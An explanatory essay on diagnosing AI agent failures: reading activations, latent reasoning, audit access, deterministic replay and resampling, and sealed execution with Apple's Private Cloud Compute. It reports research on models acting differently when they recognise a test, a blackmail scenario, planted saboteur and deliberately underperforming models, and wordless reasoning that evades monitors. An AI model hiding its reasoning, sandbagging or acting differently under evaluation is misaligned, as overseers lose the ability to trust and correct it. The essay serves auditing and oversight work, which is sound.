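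Activations can reveal some of what a model's text leaves out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test as a test, which could make it behave better than usual. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of the activations at any of those tokens mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested in its text. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

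The text did better in a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer. The model wrote that it might be in a test more often than the activation method detected this suspicion. The relevant passage was a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, and a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss it. Reading the activations at every token would require a separate language model call for each one. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of calls by averaging the activations over a stretch of text before describing them. This helped them find fabrications that ran through whole passages, but it diluted signals that appeared at only a few tokens.

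### Reasoning without words

Some models do part of their reasoning without writing it down. A reasoning model normally writes each step as text, then reads that text as input for the next step. A model with recurrent depth passes its activations through the same group of layers several times before it writes the next token, and these passes leave no text. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses this design for part of Astra. In published studies, such models have matched ordinary ones while using 50 to 90% less computing power.

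Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, said the company had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Some critics worry more about other companies going further than about Astra itself. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that the design caused the drop in monitorability. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

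The models that researchers have examined most closely are far smaller. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied two designs, Coconut and CODI, in which the model feeds its final activation back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. Each model got six of these steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answers without them.

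On arithmetic problems the models did need the steps, and the researchers could often read them. One problem asked how long Carmen spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When the researchers converted each wordless step into its ten most likely tokens, the numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in order. Depending on the model, they could find a complete expected solution in up to 65 to 93% of the problems it answered correctly. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a linear map can also recover written steps from such activations with high fidelity, in models with up to 8 billion weights.

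The method is weaker on wrong answers, which are usually the ones an investigator wants to understand. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover the reasoning without knowing the expected solution. They proposed steps that an activation might represent, changed the prompt, and checked whether the readings changed as they should if those steps were right. This gave them a verified explanation for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones. The shop could therefore treat a failed reading as a sign that an answer is doubtful, but the engineer wouldn't learn from it what went wrong.

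The results may not carry over to larger models. Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, so their wordless steps naturally resemble written ones. A model that developed its own way of reasoning might use steps that don't translate into a few numbers or words. Astra's design also differs, since it repeats layers within a token instead of feeding activations back as new inputs. For now, activations can supplement a chain of thought, but there's little evidence that an investigator could do without the text in a model as capable as Astra.

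### What outside auditors should be able to reach

An auditor outside the company usually gets none of this and has to judge a model by its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this kind of access, called black-box access, is not enough for a rigorous audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the necessary minimum and lists its advantages: it works with any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and lets the auditor try new inputs instead of relying on old records. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice.

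That guarantee doesn't hold if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of such recognition in tests where the model's text gave no hint of it. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier game in which auditors with only black-box access couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed. In the game with the planted preferences, finding the cause required either the training data or a tool built from the weights.

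AuditBench is the best evidence that activations may not be needed, because its three most successful tools worked without them. Those tools did need more than an ordinary chat window, since the investigator had to be able to remove the chat format, write the beginning of the model's answer, or have the model write as the user. A company can give auditors this access without giving it to customers or revealing any weights. This is probably the best place to start, since it was the most effective kind of access in AuditBench and among the least risky.

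Deeper access raises the security concerns that Charnock and colleagues described, and reasoning text is also sensitive. Kahn notes that competitors can train a cheaper model on another model's chain of thought, and that American companies have accused Chinese ones of doing so. Leaking the weights would be a far greater loss. These are good reasons not to publish such material or send it to every auditor, but an auditor could still see it under supervision.

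An auditor could work on the company's premises, as Wijk and colleagues did when they read OpenAI's transcripts. Or the company could keep the weights and run the tools itself. The auditor would choose the text, layer and tokens, and receive the probe's score or the autoencoder's description. The shop could ask for the same service for a disputed refund. In both cases the auditor has to trust that the company ran the right model and left nothing out.

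The company could show whether an arrangement gives auditors enough access by planting faults in some of the models they examine. Anthropic has tried this internally. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues had a person and an auditing agent examine five models. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the benign models. Tossing a coin for each model would give the same result about 3% of the time. However, the saboteurs weren't trained to conceal what they did, so the test was easier than the ones in AuditBench. An outside auditor could repeat it with better-hidden faults, first with queries alone and then with activations, to find out which faults go unnoticed at each level of access.

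## Testing a cause on a copy

Suppose the trace of the $80 refund shows that the agent read the old note about coats before it paid. The note looks like the cause, but the agent may have ignored it and miscounted the days. The engineer could find out by deleting the note and giving the agent the same claim again. Doing this on the live agent would be risky, because it is handling other customers' claims and might pay a second $80, but doing it on a copy is harmless. The shop can therefore forbid everyone to touch the live agent and still let the engineer experiment.

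### From a saved run to a comparison

Engineers call this replay. They run a recorded process again from a saved point, either unchanged or with one thing altered. For the refund, it takes five steps:

1. While the live agent works, the shop saves the model's version and settings, the full prompt, the memory notes, every tool result and the random seed (the number from which software generates its random choices).
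2. The engineer restores all of this in a copy that has no connection to the bank.
3. She runs the copy unchanged to see whether it pays the $80 again.
4. She changes one thing, in this case by deleting the note.
5. She runs the copy again and compares the results.

If the copy pays when the note is in the prompt and declines when it isn't, the note probably caused the payment. Deleting the note also shortens the prompt, which might itself affect the model, so it's safer to replace it with an irrelevant note of the same length.

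A copy can differ from the original without anyone noticing. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 situations in a simulated environment where tools failed at random and a simple program replaced the language model. When they restored each situation five times with the original seed, the five copies always agreed with one another. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved data didn't include how far the original run had got through its sequence of random numbers, so every copy started that sequence from the beginning. Once they saved this position too, the copies matched the original run in all 24 situations.

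An engineer should therefore compare an unchanged copy with the original run, not just with another copy. Comparing only the outcomes may not be enough. In this experiment the final results were the same every time because the program retried each failed call until it worked.

The engineer also has to decide whether to change what the agent reads or the world it acts on. Suppose the agent had earlier marked the coat as faulty in the order database. If she deletes that action from the agent's history but leaves the database unchanged, she tests only the effect of reading about the action. To measure its whole effect, she has to start the copy from a point before the agent took it. The state of the world can matter a lot. In ChainSWE, a benchmark cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, coding agents fix a series of bugs. They fixed 58.9% when each bug came with a correct version of the earlier code,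 but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier repairs.

Sometimes it is more useful to change a text's apparent source than its content. In another study that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a memory file. The models then openly corrected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often. The engineer could test this by keeping the wording of the note about coats and changing only who supposedly wrote it.

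### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same claim should produce the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how its software splits up long sums. The same refund claim may therefore produce slightly different token scores at noon, when the server is busy, than at midnight. The model usually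 picks the same token, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one it picks, and the model builds the rest of its text on that token.

Text generation hardly ever uses operations whose results depend on the order in which parallel processors finish, though many engineers had blamed that unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, points out that repeating the same multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time, even on a highly parallel chip. From the user's point of view, the number of other people using the server is what varies.

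The company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The researchers then replaced the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

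This made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the new kernels. One improvement to the kernels reduced their time to 42 seconds.

### What serving systems offer in 2026

The shop can get repeatable output if it runs the model itself. vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving language models, both have a mode based on such kernels. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as a beta feature. With a fixed seed, that mode also gives repeatable output at temperatures above zero, and SGLang's *deterministic inference* lists the same ability.

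How well these modes work depends on the model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared token scores bit for bit while varying how the server processed the same text. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, which isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, both programs' modes showed mismatches in every kind of test.

One of these tests is especially relevant to replay, because a copy that starts at step five reads in text that the original run wrote one token at a time, and the software may do the arithmetic differently for reading and writing. In one configuration of SGLang's mode, only 3 of 384 such comparisons matched, even with Llama. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the text, but it can when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Qin and colleagues built a serving program with a formal proof of its determinism, and it passed all 5,488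 comparisons.

These modes can also be slow. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the time per token at 1.59 to 6.34 times normal for SGLang's mode and 2.83 to 10.3 times for vLLM's. Their system takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time, because it keeps the fast kernels and stops the software from choosing among them according to the batch. *CoRun* (2026) also avoids special kernels, by padding batches to a fixed shape. Xin and colleagues found that, without such measures, changing only the load on SGLang changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

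The shop would have to run its live traffic in deterministic mode, because a copy is certain to match the original run only if the original ran in the same mode, and nobody knows in advance which claims will lead to a dispute. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing determinism cut a whole batch's throughput by 56%, and suggests that this may be why companies mostly keep such modes for debugging. If the shop switches the mode on only after a complaint, the engineer can compare copies with one another, but the unchanged copy may not repeat the original mistake. The hardware also has to match, since the number and type of chips affect the output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

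If the shop rents its model, it has much less control. OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says results will be "mostly deterministic" and that a fingerprint will change when the company changes its configuration. Microsoft's *reproducible output* says answers can differ even when the seed and the fingerprint match. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user on OpenAI's forum reports that the newer interface has no seed setting. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a rented model and reproduced none of four answers, while their own server reproduced all 34. Four is a small sample, but the shop shouldn't count on exact replay from a rented model.

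### Resampling from a chosen step

When a copy can't repeat the original run exactly, the engineer can compare failure rates. She restores the state before a step, runs the agent from there many times, and counts the failures. Then she does the same with the original step kept in place.

Suppose that at step five the refund agent decided to treat the coat as faulty. From just before step five, 10 of 100 continuations pay the refund wrongly. With the original step five kept, 85 of another 100 do. The difference and its standard error are:

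difference = 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75

standard error = √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100 + 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.047

The 95% confidence interval is about 66 to 84 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. In this situation, the original step five made a wrong payment far more likely than the agent's usual choice. The agent also seldom makes the original choice. If that choice leads to failure 85% of the time, the agent can make it in at most about 12% of the continuations where it chooses step five again, because only 10% of those fail. The original step five was therefore closer to an unlucky slip than to a habit.

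The engineer still doesn't know why the agent made the mistake. This choice may be possible only because of the note about coats. The result also may not apply to other claims or to a newer version of the model.

Suppose instead that 85 of 100 continuations had failed in both cases. Step five would appear to make no difference, but the note might be leading the agent to the same decision almost every time. Resampling varies only the random part of the agent's behavior, so it can miss a cause that always has the same effect. To test the note, the engineer has to edit it and resample again.

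She could detect an effect this large with far fewer runs. With 20 continuations on each side, the standard error would still be only about 10 points. Small effects take many more runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 10% to 15%, she would need nearly 700 continuations on each side.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) resamples sentences in a chain of thought to measure how much each one changes the distribution of final answers. In the small reasoning models it examined, sentences that made a plan or dealt with uncertainty had more influence than those that did a calculation or recalled a fact. In the refund agent's reasoning, "I'll treat this coat as faulty" might therefore matter more than "October 3 to November 15 is 43 days". A model may also return to an idea after an experimenter removes it, and *Thought Branches* (2025) measures this resilience by resampling repeatedly.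 If the refund agent kept returning to the idea that the coat was faulty, removing one sentence would understate that idea's influence.

### Blame for steps that work together

Resampling can make a harmless early step look like the cause of a failure. If the engineer starts the copy at step three, the agent also gets a new chance at step five, so most continuations succeed even if step three was harmless. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) addresses this by attributing the failure to the latest step from which a statistically significant share of runs still succeed when restarted. This works well if the outcome is nearly settled after the decisive step. In the worked example, however, 15 of 100 runs still recover after the original step five. That share is significant, so the rule would select a later step. Comparing the failure rates before and after each step avoids the problem.

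Two steps may also cause a failure only in combination. Suppose the agent pays wrongly only if it both trusts the note and skips the policy. Correcting either mistake would prevent the payment, so each looks fully responsible and the blame adds up to 200%. Shah divides the blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each step adds to the chance of failure across every possible order of adding the steps. In an artificial model with two such steps and an irrelevant third, the method assigned them 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. The shares added up to 0.909, close to the expected 0.91. Shah tested the method only on artificial models with known causes, so it's unclear how well it works on real agents.

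*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used language-model agents in a simulated shop with refunds, orders and product recalls. An AI investigator read a failed run, chose one step and proposed a different action. The researchers restored the state before that step and checked that every earlier tool result was identical, byte for byte. They carried out the new action and let the original agent continue from there five times. They also let it continue five times from its original action, and subtracted that success rate from the rate with the new action, because an agent may succeed on a second try without any help.

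Across 62 failures, the best of 13 investigators, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points on average. The differences between models weren't statistically significant, and five of the failures weren't repaired by any model. The estimate for any single failure is rough, since its standard error can reach 32 points with five continuations on each side.

Canale and Soulis score an investigator by whether its repair works, so nobody has to label the decisive step. They cite a study of older benchmarks which found that always naming the last step matched the labels 67 to 96% of the time. In their own test, a strong model did 17.1 points worse when it had to change the last step. But a repair can work without revealing the original cause. For example, an investigator might make the agent reread the policy just before paying, which could prevent the wrong refund whether the note or a miscount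 was the cause.

### Recorded answers and simulated services

A copy of the refund agent will query the order database and try to send money through the bank. The database may have changed since the original run, and the payment would be real. Shah's method excludes tools with real side effects. The engineer can give the copy either the responses that the tools returned in the original run or a simulated version of each service.

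| What the copy does | With recorded answers | With a simulated service |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the same question as the original agent | Gets exactly the same answer | Gets the same answer if the simulation is accurate and starts from the right data |
| Asks a new question | Gets no answer | Gets a plausible answer, which may be wrong |
| Pays a refund | Gets the old confirmation, if the amount is the same | Changes a simulated account, and later steps can see the new balance |

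Recorded answers quickly become unusable once a copy departs from the original. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-ran conversations on the rented model, 52 of 56 calls no longer matched the recorded ones. A simulation can continue indefinitely, but an error in it affects every run, as with StrongDM's imitations of outside services. It makes sense to use recorded answers while a copy's calls still match the recording, then switch to a simulation and note where each copy switched.

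Engineers can avoid running any tools by replaying only one decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps everything before a decision fixed, edits the text that the model sees at that point, and compares samples of its decisions. The shop could use this method to test whether the note makes the agent more likely to choose "approve". The test costs little to run and can't send a payment, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have corrected itself later.

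### Other agents and missing models

Copying one agent isn't enough if its messages affect others. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method called C3 for agents that work together. C3 fixes the history up to a decision, samples different messages from one agent, and measures how well the whole group then does. The engineer therefore needs working copies of all the agents that might respond. Timing can also affect the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp mention software that runs several tasks at once and draws random numbers for all of them from a single sequence, so the numbers a task gets can depend on which task goes first.

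The model may also become unavailable. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but sometimes only two weeks for a preview. It scheduled the August 2025 version of GPT-5 for removal from its API on December 11, 2026, about 16 months after release. Some customers may be able to arrange continued access, but a shop with a two-year-old dispute could easily find that nobody will run the model for it. A shop that uses a model with public weights can keep its own copy. Access can also end much sooner for security reasons, as it did for the main model in the Hugging Face investigation.

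Testing a replacement model won't show what caused the original problem. If a newer model ignored the note about coats, the engineer would learn only that the problem is gone.

### What to keep and when to delete it

Resampling requires less data than exact replay, but it still requires the most private part.

| What the shop has to store | Resampling from a step | Exact replay |
|---|---|---|
| The full text that the model received, including the customer's message and the memory notes | Yes | Yes |
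| The exact model version, or its weights, with the temperature and other settings | Yes | Yes |
| The version of the software that connects the model to its tools | Yes | Yes |
| Tool results, and the state of any database the copy will use | Yes, unless the test covers a single decision | Yes |
| The seed and the position in the random sequence | No | Yes |
| The serving software, its mode, and the number and type of chips | No | Yes |

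Rerunning a single decision on a copy requires at least the text, the model and its settings. If the shop promises to delete customers' messages once it has settled their claims, it won't be able to rerun those decisions afterwards, because the settings and the seed are useless without the text.

The shop could keep a disguised version, with invented names and medical details. Before it deletes the original, it should resample both versions and check that they fail about equally often. If the disguised version fails less often, the fault may depend on a detail the shop removed. This check doesn't prove that the disguise protects the customer, because an unusual order or date might still identify her.

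Alternatively, the shop could run the tests before it deletes the message and keep only the results. A payment on day 43 breaks a simple rule, so software could flag it the same day, run 100 copies with the note and 100 without it, and record the two failure rates. The shop could then delete the customer's message on time and still know whether the note caused the error. But this works only for causes that someone thought to test before the message was deleted. If the engineer later suspects that the customer's wording misled the agent, she can't test that by changing the message.

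## Systems that their own operators cannot enter

The shop could protect its customers further by running the refund agent under sealed execution, which prevents the machine's operators, including the shop's own engineers, from reading or changing the running software's state. When the agent pays the $80, the engineer has only the records that the shop decided in advance to let out of the machine.

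### How a machine can shut out its owner

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read everything in memory. Sealed execution needs a processor with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even the operating system can't enter. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the hardware features involved. Together they work roughly like this:

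1. The processor sets aside memory for the sealed program and stops other software from reading it.
2. It encrypts the program's data before sending it to the memory chips, using a key that no software can read. Anyone who copies the memory gets scrambled data, although they can still see which parts of it the program uses.
3. As the software loads, the hardware measures it by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
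4. The hardware signs a report of the measurement with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. This signed report is an attestation.
5. The owner of a secret, such as a decryption key, checks the attestation and releases the secret only if the measurement matches approved software.

Software loads in stages, so the hardware combines the fingerprints into one. If cᵢ is the stage now loading, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values, a typical rule is:

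mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ))

Changing any stage, or the order of the stages, changes the final value.

The last step lets companies that don't trust one another run an agent together. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent, its language model and its tools into separate sealed virtual machines on one device. Each machine starts from a public image that contains no secrets. The model's owner sends the weights after checking the attestation, and the agent's developer does the same with the prompts and code. The system ran less than 5.15% slower than ordinary programs. The researchers used a prototype because no commercial hardware with the Arm design it needs was available.

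### What an attestation leaves open

An attestation shows which software started on a genuine chip, but not whether that software is any good. A model that pays refunds on day 43 produces the same valid attestation every time.

Attestation can still help with diagnosis. If the shop includes the policy file in the measured software, the attestation will show whether the agent started with last year's policy. A stored attestation for each run would also have given Liu and Chen some of the version history that their trading system lacked. But the delivery date, the customer's message and the note about coats reach the agent after the measurement, so an attestation can't rule them out as causes.

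The measurement may be incomplete. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's sealed AI service in which the security company Trail of Bits stressed that settings outside the measurement can change what the software does. An attacker who takes over the system after it starts may also be able to alter it. An auditor learns little from a fingerprint unless she can link it to source code, ideally by building an identical program herself.

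Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, since anyone with access to the manufacturer's signing keys could produce a false attestation without owning a chip. People with physical access to a machine may be able to extract keys from it. Other attacks use software, for example to change the processor's voltage and cause errors that leak a key.

Sealing one part of an agent doesn't protect the rest. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, point out that memory services, tools and messages between agents may all lie outside the protected area. In an example from Gloria Z, a user seals a bot on a rented server, but Anthropic can read the prompts the bot sends to Claude. These gaps weaken privacy but help with diagnosis. Even if the shop seals its agent completely, the bank still has a record of the $80 payment, and the order database may have logged the date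 it gave the agent.

### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The device chooses only servers whose attested software appears in a public log, and encrypts each request so that only those servers can read it. The server deletes the request once it has replied.

Apple gives two reasons for keeping its own staff out. Engineers who repair a cloud service usually have powerful access to its servers, so they might accidentally copy customers' data during an outage, and criminals try to steal their login details to get the same access. Apple therefore left out interactive debugging tools and remote shells, which let engineers type commands into a distant machine. Nobody can switch a server into developer mode. The servers have no general-purpose logging, and only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and reviewed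 in advance can leave them.

This removes an engineer's access to nearly everything in the trace and to any activations, and the engineer can't change a live run. If a summary of an email is wrong, the user has the email and the summary, but Apple has neither. The request also reaches Apple without the user's name or internet address, so Apple can't simply look up which server handled it. The user may therefore be the only person who can supply the input needed to reproduce the fault.

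### How outsiders investigate

Apple publishes every production version of the software within 90 days of entering it in the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a Virtual Research Environment in which anyone with a suitable Mac can run a slightly modified copy, change it, step through it with a debugger and send it requests. Apple has also released some of the source code, including the program that filters the logs. It pays people who find security flaws, from $50,000 for an accidental disclosure of data up to $1 million for an attack that runs the attacker's own code with full permissions.

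This works well for faults in the software around the model. The research environment uses demonstration models, so it may not reproduce a mistake by the model that serves customers. A fault that depends on heavy traffic or one defective server might not appear there either.

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) investigated the live service from the user's side. Each device holds a long-lived credential that shows it may use the service. When the researchers replaced the credential's signature with zeros, the server still accepted their requests, as long as they also sent a valid one-time token. Apple's published source code contains a check that should have rejected the credential, but the check appears to be inactive, possibly because of a setting. The flaw doesn't let an attacker bypass authorization entirely, but it shows that reading the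 source isn't enough to know how the live service behaves. Outsiders also can't check the published programs against Apple's source by building identical copies from it.

The researchers then disabled security features on a Mac so that they could send the model their own questions. Between December 2025 and early March 2026 they ran MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test. When they gave the model five worked examples before each question, the method Apple used in 2024, it scored noticeably lower than Apple had reported. They suggest several reasons, including a different version of the test, different settings or a different model, but couldn't determine which was responsible.

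They did find some faults that ordinary server metrics might miss. On a harder version of the test, the model sometimes reasoned in circles and never gave an answer, particularly on engineering, physics and chemistry questions. These requests took a median of about 22 seconds. Response-time metrics might show that some requests were slow, but not that the model was stuck on a physics problem.

Another outside researcher earned a $150,000 reward for finding a security flaw in the service, as he explains in Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that the flaw let him send data about AI requests from a server to his own machine. Shutting out the operator therefore does not guarantee protection against intruders.

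### What the missing logs may cost

Trail of Bits' *PCC* praises the security of Apple's design but argues that the fixed logs could make the service less reliable. Over time, the requests people send to a model may come to differ from its training data, and its answers may get worse. Engineers usually detect this by comparing recent inputs with older ones. If Apple's metrics cover only the health of its servers, its engineers can't make that comparison.

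Trail of Bits wrote this in 2024 based only on Apple's announcement, without measuring anything. It remains unclear how much longer repairs take on a sealed service, or how many faults go unnoticed. Apple can avoid some of these delays and missed faults by testing its models thoroughly before release, on machines that hold no customer data. But it can't learn from those tests how customers' requests will change after release.

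### Moving the sealed machines to Google

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centers for its most demanding tasks, including agents that use tools. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a combination of Intel processors, NVIDIA chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still controls the software and keeps a permanent list of the hardware in use. Users' devices accept only software versions Apple has approved. The attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers for any component that could leak users' data.

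This partly answers an objection from Trail of Bits, which pointed out that Apple effectively owned the keys behind its own attestations. With two manufacturers, a false attestation should require both to fail or cooperate, at least for those components on Google's machines.

Shrivastava asks in *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech* whether Apple can keep its privacy promise while relying on other companies' technology. Apple says its requirements haven't changed, but it said at launch that it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer. It promised researchers access to live servers in a research mode, which should reveal faults that a simulated server can't reproduce. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, told a conference that sealed hardware isn't enough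 without public software, anonymous requests and supply chain checks.

Agents make diagnosis harder. A contents list of Apple's security guide, captured by ConductAtlas, includes an agent that coordinates tools across several servers and another that keeps a limited amount of information between requests. A user can often supply everything the model read when a single request goes wrong, but if an agent goes wrong at its sixth step, the cause may be a tool result that the user never saw and the server has already deleted.

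### An agent that owns its password

TEE_HEE is an AI agent with its own account on the social network X. Members of Nous Research, Teleport and Flashbots built it to show that nobody was secretly writing an AI's posts. Developers who know an ordinary agent's password can post in its name, and promising to forget the password doesn't prove that they can't.

The developers first gave the sealed program the login for an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and changed the password to one it had generated. It then did the same with the X account, linked it to the email address, and removed phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions. Right after the program reset the password, the hardware produced an attestation that included the account's name. Anyone could compare this attestation with the published code to check that the program had taken over the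 account.

The makers could read the posts like anyone else and could switch off the sealed machine, but they could not log in to it or change the running program. They had arranged for the program to print the account's login details in a debug log seven days after launch, so that they could recover the account. If they had cut the power before then, they might have lost the password for good, unless the program had stored an encrypted copy.

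The language model ran outside the sealed machine. The agent reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models, and the makers acknowledge that they had to trust OpenRouter to do this faithfully. A dishonest employee there could have changed the agent's posts without affecting the attestation. X could presumably have taken control of the agent's account too. The makers also wrote the agent's code, so they strongly influenced what it posted even if they never intervened after launch.

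TEE_HEE needed to keep its passwords and private keys secret, but its makers note that its memory, code and model could be public as long as nobody could tamper with them. An agent like this could publish a full trace of every run, which would let anyone diagnose its faults. Apple can't publish such traces because they would contain its users' data.

### Comparing secrets and watching for misuse

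Sealed models could also act as go-betweens. Suppose the shop and a competitor suspect that some customers use the same receipt to claim refunds from both, but neither wants to show the other its customer list. Each could send its list to a sealed model that reports only the number of matches and then deletes both lists. A 2025 proposal, Trusted Capable Model Environments, describes such arrangements, in which both sides trust a model that keeps no memory and has strict limits on its inputs and outputs.

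If the model reports no matches, neither company can easily tell whether it missed some, because neither has both lists. They could test it beforehand on invented lists with known matches, and an attestation would show that the same model later handled the real ones. But one company could hide an instruction to the model in its real list, and the earlier test wouldn't reveal it.

Gloria Z considers a similar approach to monitoring AI for misuse. A company would have to run every request through safety filters inside the sealed machine, and a second sealed system would judge any conversations the filters flagged. An auditor would check the code and the attestations without reading anyone's conversations. The auditor could also send prepared harmful requests to see how many the filters miss.

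Gloria Z wrote her analysis as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which doesn't necessarily share her views. She is hopeful about the approach but raises serious objections to using it to enforce an international treaty on AI. A government might have physical access to the machines and influence over the chips' manufacturer, which a dishonest cloud company usually wouldn't have. An attestation also covers only one virtual machine, so the operator could start another without filters on the same chip, and the auditor might never know.

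Even a small hidden share of a data center's computing power could matter. Gloria Z imagines 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second, of which the operator hides 1%:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ calculations per second

At that rate, the operator would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁴ calculations, a strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. Auditors could look for hidden work by measuring electricity use or repeating randomly chosen calculations. They could also read the chips' performance counters, but these can leak the private data that the sealed machine is meant to protect. She doesn't think anyone has a settled way to account for all of a data center's computing power.

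### Choosing telemetry before the faults are known

NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* recommends that operators of sealed models receive enough telemetry (the logs and measurements that a running system sends out) to fix outages, but not enough to reconstruct private data. This recommendation covers a crashed server but not the $80 refund, because the agent was running normally when it issued it.

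Google enforces such limits in its software for developers of sealed services. Developers list the permitted metrics in advance, along with the few categories that each metric may use, and a separate program removes everything else. Otherwise, a compromised service could send out customers' data disguised as measurements. Operators can examine this filtering program, but they can't copy the sealed service's memory or trace its execution.

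The choice of categories determines which faults the shop can notice. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 claims a week and normally approves 80% of them. The note about coats leads it to approve 50 late claims that it should have declined, so the approval rate rises to 80.5%. Chance typically moves the weekly rate by about 0.4 points, so nobody would notice. But suppose 100 of the claims concern that supplier's coats, and the agent normally approves 40 of them. The approval rate for those coats jumps from 40% to 90%, far more than chance could explain.

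The shop can't protect privacy and break the figures down by everything that might matter. With 200 suppliers, 10 refund reasons and 60 possible delays, measured in days, there are 120,000 possible combinations for 10,000 claims. Most combinations that occur would contain a single claim. Someone who knew what a customer had bought, and when and why she returned it, could look up whether the shop had paid her.

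Counting rule violations is better because it doesn't require a list of causes. The shop could count payments made after day 30 for which the warehouse hadn't reported a fault. If the shop took delivery dates from the same database as the agent, the count would miss a wrong date, so the shop should get the dates from the delivery company instead.

When a fault does slip through, the shop has three main ways to investigate it.

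| Method | What the engineer can see | Whether it can explain the original fault | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency access | Whatever is still on the live machine | Only if the evidence has survived | Someone can read customers' data |
| New telemetry in a later release | The new measurements | No, only similar faults that happen later | A few more figures leave the machine |
| A test copy with synthetic data | Everything the copy does | Only if she can recreate the input | None, if the data is truly invented |

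Emergency access is the fastest method, but customers then have to trust whoever can use it. In the preview version of Google's software, unstructured logs can leave the sealed area without inspection. In the finished version, Google plans either to block these logs or to make them readable only through a visible "break glass" procedure. Apple rejects emergency access. If the shop wants it, the published software should show that the procedure exists, and every use should leave a public record. Even then, the engineer may find little to read if the service deletes each claim after deciding it.

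New telemetry protects privacy better but takes time. Suppose the shop needs a week to review and release a new version, and the fault recurs every five days on average, so each round takes about 12 days. If the engineer tests the five possible causes one at a time, she could need four rounds, or about 48 days, to rule out four and identify the fifth. If she adds a counter for each cause in a single release, she will probably have an answer in about 12 days.

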